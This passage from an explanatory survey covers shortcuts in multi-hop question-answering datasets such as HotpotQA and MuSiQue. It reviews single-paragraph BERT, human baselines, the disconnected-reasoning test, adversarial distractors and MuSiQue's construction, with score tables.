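| Qwen 3.7 Max | 2026 | 90.0% | 75.7% |

The sample is small, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's loss is only four questions, but the difference between GPT-4o and the 2026 models is far too large to be due to chance. The newer models' remaining errors come largely from the distractors. On the full set of 790 questions, between 64% and 70% of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path.

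Competing paths are much harder for models to resist in long documents. Tao and colleagues hid true and competing chains in texts of up to 575,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had lost little accuracy on the shorter texts, answered only 41.2% correctly. Some of that difference probably comes from the difficulty of finding a few relevant sentences in so much text, rather than from the competing paths.

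## How many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one paragraph?

Better distractors can force a model to make two hops only if the question needs two documents. To find out how many questions do, Min and colleagues built a model that processes each paragraph separately. It scored almost as well as the best models of the time.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

The single-paragraph BERT model joins the question to one of the ten paragraphs and passes the combined text through BERT. It computes four scores from the output. y<sub>span</sub>, y<sub>yes</sub> and y<sub>no</sub> score whether the answer is a phrase from the paragraph, "yes" or "no", respectively, and y<sub>empty</sub> scores how likely the paragraph is to lack an answer. The model also picks the most probable start and end of a phrase, in case the answer is one.

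It repeats this for each of the ten paragraphs and chooses the paragraph j with the lowest "no answer" score:

j = argmin<sub>i</sub> y<sub>empty</sub>(i)

It then gives whichever kind of answer scored highest for that paragraph. During training, the target for y<sub>empty</sub> was 0 for a paragraph that contained the answer and 1 for any other.

No information passes between paragraphs, so when the model reads the paragraph about Peter Schmeichel, it has no access to the one that names him as Kasper's father. It can choose Peter's paragraph only because that paragraph, on its own, looks like a good match for the question.

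Min and colleagues' single-paragraph BERT reached 67.08 F1 on the development set. The best model on the public leaderboard in early March 2019 scored 69.76 F1 on the hidden test set, and several models designed to combine paragraphs were within two points of single-paragraph BERT.

When the model had to work with paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia, its F1 was only 38.40. The word-matching search often failed to find the supporting documents, so the low score does not mean that most questions needed two hops. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.12, and adding the two supporting documents to those 500 raised its score to 53.12. Failed searches therefore account for about half of the loss from 67.08. Most of the multi-hop models on the leaderboard also scored between 36 and 41 in this setting, though one, Cognitive Graph, reached 48.87.

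### People with a document missing

Min and colleagues ran a similar test on graduate students in language processing, using 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw nine, without the supporting paragraph that provides the first hop, and scored 82.06.

The loss was only five points, but the test probably overstates how many questions need only one document. A student who had narrowed the answer to two or three candidates could often guess correctly. Some students may also have already known the missing fact.

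The researchers got a better estimate by reading 100 other bridge questions themselves. They sorted the questions by what made a one-hop answer possible, given the supplied paragraphs.

| Category | Questions | Example | Could better distractors force two hops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught | Already needs two |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer | Yes |
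| Redundant evidence | 26 | The industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures | No |
| Single-hop by wording | 8 | The release date of an album by Poison | No |
| Excluded | 4 | Wrong or ambiguous reference answers | – |

The Hefferline question needs two hops because the distractors mention several other universities. The Kaiser Ventures question also describes the founder as the "father of modern American shipbuilding", but the company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the description. A distractor can't give the company another founder without contradicting the true article. ADDDOC failed for the same reason on the question about Jennifer Kent's first film.

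Better distractors could therefore help with the 35 questions in the second row, but not with the 34 that have redundant evidence or single-hop wording. Even perfect distractors would leave about a third of bridge questions answerable from one paragraph. Because the sample is small, the share that already needs two hops could be anywhere from about 19% to 37%.

Jiang and Bansal also recommended the Corliss Archer question as a model of good design, but the two papers disagree less than they seem to. The answer is Chief of Protocol, a post that the actress Shirley Temple held. The question is worded so vaguely that a paragraph about another actress in government would supply a rival answer, and Min and colleagues note that Wikipedia has many such paragraphs. ADDDOC could also create a rival by copying Temple's article and changing her name and post.

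To test how well their model could do from the type of answer alone, Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The Corliss Archer question became "What government position was held", which doesn't mention the film or the role. F1 fell from 67.08 to 52.13, so the model kept more than three-quarters of its score.

### Comparison questions and an overall estimate

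Comparison questions mostly resisted the model. Min and colleagues used a program to sort them by wording, which left 2% unsorted.

| Type of comparison | Share | Example | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 45% | Which of two writers was born first? | 54.46 |
| Depends on the facts | 36% | Are two things both magazines? | 56.16 |
| Single-hop | 17% | Which of two writers was from England? | 70.54 |

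Most of these questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50. Single-paragraph BERT did little better on the first two types. A question asking whether two things are both magazines needs both articles if the answer is "yes", but if one of them is not a magazine, its article alone is enough to answer "no".

Min and colleagues give no count for the whole dataset, but their figures imply a rough one. Bridge questions make up about 79% of the development set, and 69 of the 100 they read needed only one paragraph. Adding the single-hop comparison questions gives

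0.79 × 69% + 0.21 × 17% ≈ 58%.

If one article were enough for all the comparisons that depend on the facts, the total would be about 66%. The small sample of bridge questions adds an uncertainty of about seven points either way. Jiang and Bansal counted 26 shortcuts in 50 bridge questions, a lower rate than 69 in 100, but they included only shortcuts that work by matching words.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar figure with an even more restricted model. It scored each sentence separately against the question and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. The chosen sentence contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. On SQuAD, where few questions need more than one hop, the model's figure was 88.0%.

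One example question asks for the city where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The answer is in a sentence that describes The Oberoi Group as "a hotel company" with its head office in Delhi. That sentence shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without knowing how the family and the company are related.

Finding the right sentence is easier than picking out the answer, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their figure may be too high for this reason, though they think such sentences are a minority. They recommend that anyone building a multi-hop dataset run this kind of model on it first.

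They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model given only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a model that also read the paragraphs. Many of the random names were probably the wrong kind of answer, the same weakness Min and colleagues found in the distractors.

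### Harder distractors from real paragraphs

Since 35 of the 100 bridge questions had weak distractors, Min and colleagues looked for stronger ones among real Wikipedia paragraphs, whereas ADDDOC writes false documents. For each question, they had single-paragraph BERT score the 50 paragraphs most similar to the question in wording. They then used the eight with the lowest "no answer" scores, which the model was most likely to mistake for the source of the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors.

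A second version first filtered out candidates that were not about the same type of thing as the supporting documents, so that a question about a person would get distractors about people.

| Distractors in the test | F1, original training | F1, after retraining on the harder distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen to mislead the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Chosen to mislead, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

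The harder distractors lowered the model's score by 20 points, and retraining recovered 13 of those points. The retrained model still read each paragraph alone, so it could not have learned to connect two documents. It must have learned other clues that separate supporting documents from the new distractors. Its score on the original distractors fell by eight points, which suggests that some of its earlier clues were specific to those distractors.

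Jiang and Bansal's retrained models may have recovered in the same way, or they may have learned to make the first hop. To tell which, researchers need a test that prevents the models from connecting the documents and measures how much of the score remains.

### Disconnected reasoning

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches its answer by combining its outputs on separate parts of the text, none of which contains all the supporting facts.

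One example question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. A model can answer "India" by finding the only sentence that dates a country's independence. It can separately find the only sentence about the Cold War and mark both sentences as evidence. Its answer and evidence are then correct, even though it never compared the two dates.

The test works on any model. The researchers run the model twice on a question's ten paragraphs, leaving out a different one of the two supporting paragraphs each time, and keep the answer in which the model has more confidence. For each question, they take the lower of this answer's score and the model's score with all ten paragraphs. The average of these lower scores measures how much of the model's performance remains when it is never given both supporting paragraphs together.

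They applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model that could read all ten paragraphs at once. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and 17.5 of those points depended on having both documents. Their version of the recurrent baseline scored 60.2, and about the same number of its points depended on having both documents. Nearly all of XLNet's improvement was therefore in points that did not require combining facts. As a check, they also trained an XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the test as on the original data, as it should.

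XLNet may have earned more than 17.5 points by combining facts, so Trivedi and colleagues' conclusion that it earned only 17.5 that way is slightly too strong. The 17.5 points are those that needed both documents. With Kasper Schmeichel's article missing, a model might still answer "World's Best Goalkeeper" because no other answer is available, but that does not show that it ignored the article when it had it.

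The test also casts doubt on whether a model that marks the right evidence is doing multi-hop reasoning. An XLNet trained on the split data identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2, although it never received both in the same input. Supporting-fact supervision helped Jiang and Bansal's baseline resist distractors, but a model can learn to mark the right sentences without connecting them.

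### Comparing the repairs

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a way to make HotpotQA harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. They made three versions of each question's text, one with both supporting documents and two that are each missing one of them. A model has to classify each version as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. If it is wrong about any of the three, it gets no credit for its answer.

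They then compared this change with ADDDOC by training XLNet to score as high as it could without ever seeing both supporting documents together. A lower score therefore means that disconnected reasoning works less well on the data. The scores below are for both giving the answer and marking the supporting sentences.

| Data | F1 from disconnected reasoning |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA with ADDDOC's documents | 47 |
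| HotpotQA with Trivedi and colleagues' change | 36 |
| Both | 33 |

The 47 points on ADDDOC's data are surprising. Without the document about Sachin Warrier, for example, the remaining text gives no way to tell whether he worked for Tata Consultancy Services or the "Valencia Street Circuit". Some of the points must come from comparison questions, which ADDDOC leaves unchanged, and from questions that need only one document. XLNet may also have learned to recognise the false copies by their odd wording, since it trained on similar ones.

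Trivedi and colleagues' change also has a weakness, because removing a document makes the text less similar to the question, and a model might notice the gap without following the chain. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ChainCheck* on MuSiQue, the dataset behind several of the newer distractor tests. In pairs where one text was complete and the other lacked one hop, a simple classifier that used only features such as length and shared words scored the complete text higher about 92% of the time.

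Replacing a name instead of removing a document reduced this to about 57%, close to chance. But edited text can also be recognised by its wording. Han and colleagues had a language model score how probable the wording of each HotpotQA passage was, one passage at a time, and the scores distinguished the original text from the edited text in 99.7% of pairs. They did not test ADDDOC, but it also replaces names in real articles, so its copies may be just as easy to recognise.

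### What a language model may already know

Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA questions without the supporting document that identifies the bridge entity. The model still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on the original data. They take this as evidence that large language models use shortcuts even without training on HotpotQA.

The gap between the two scores is only a rough measure, because the question sets differed in size (5,000 and 4,174). The same model scored only about 50 on HotpotQA in another of the paper's tests with a similar prompt, so the 68.7 may come from an easier set.

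Memory is a larger problem, because a model that learned in training that Peter Schmeichel is Kasper's father could make both hops without Kasper's article, and the test would count this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues warn that their test is unfair to such models. Llama-2's training data probably included much of Wikipedia, so some of its 44.2 points could come from sound reasoning with remembered facts, or from remembered answers.

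Bhuiya and colleagues do not report how the model performs when given no paragraphs, which would show how many questions it could answer from memory. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports this test for newer models on MuSiQue and concludes that they relied on the supplied documents rather than memory.

### Building questions that need every step

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose group also developed the test for disconnected reasoning, designed *MuSiQue* (2021) to keep shortcuts out of the questions from the start. They illustrate the problem with a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel that the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A reader can answer it without knowing that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, because the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel.

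The researchers began with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and his name appears in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They then hid the linking name in the second question and discarded the pair if trained models could usually still answer it, because the second question then did not depend on the first. They also discarded pairs whose first question the models could answer without any text.

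They joined the remaining pairs into chains of two to four hops, and crowd workers turned each chain into one natural question. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are supporting paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so they look like plausible sources of an answer.

To compare the datasets fairly, the researchers trained models on about 20,000 questions from each.

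| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |

The one-paragraph model lost more than half its score, while people lost only 6.5 points. Much of the difference comes from discarding pairs that did not depend on each other. Without that step, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2. Its score also depended on where the distractors came from. With ten paragraphs per question, it scored 42.5 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but 28.0 when they came from the supporting paragraphs of other questions.

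MuSiQue did not eliminate disconnected reasoning. A model that never saw all the supporting documents together scored 37.8, about four-fifths of the 47.3 that the same type of model scored when it had them all.
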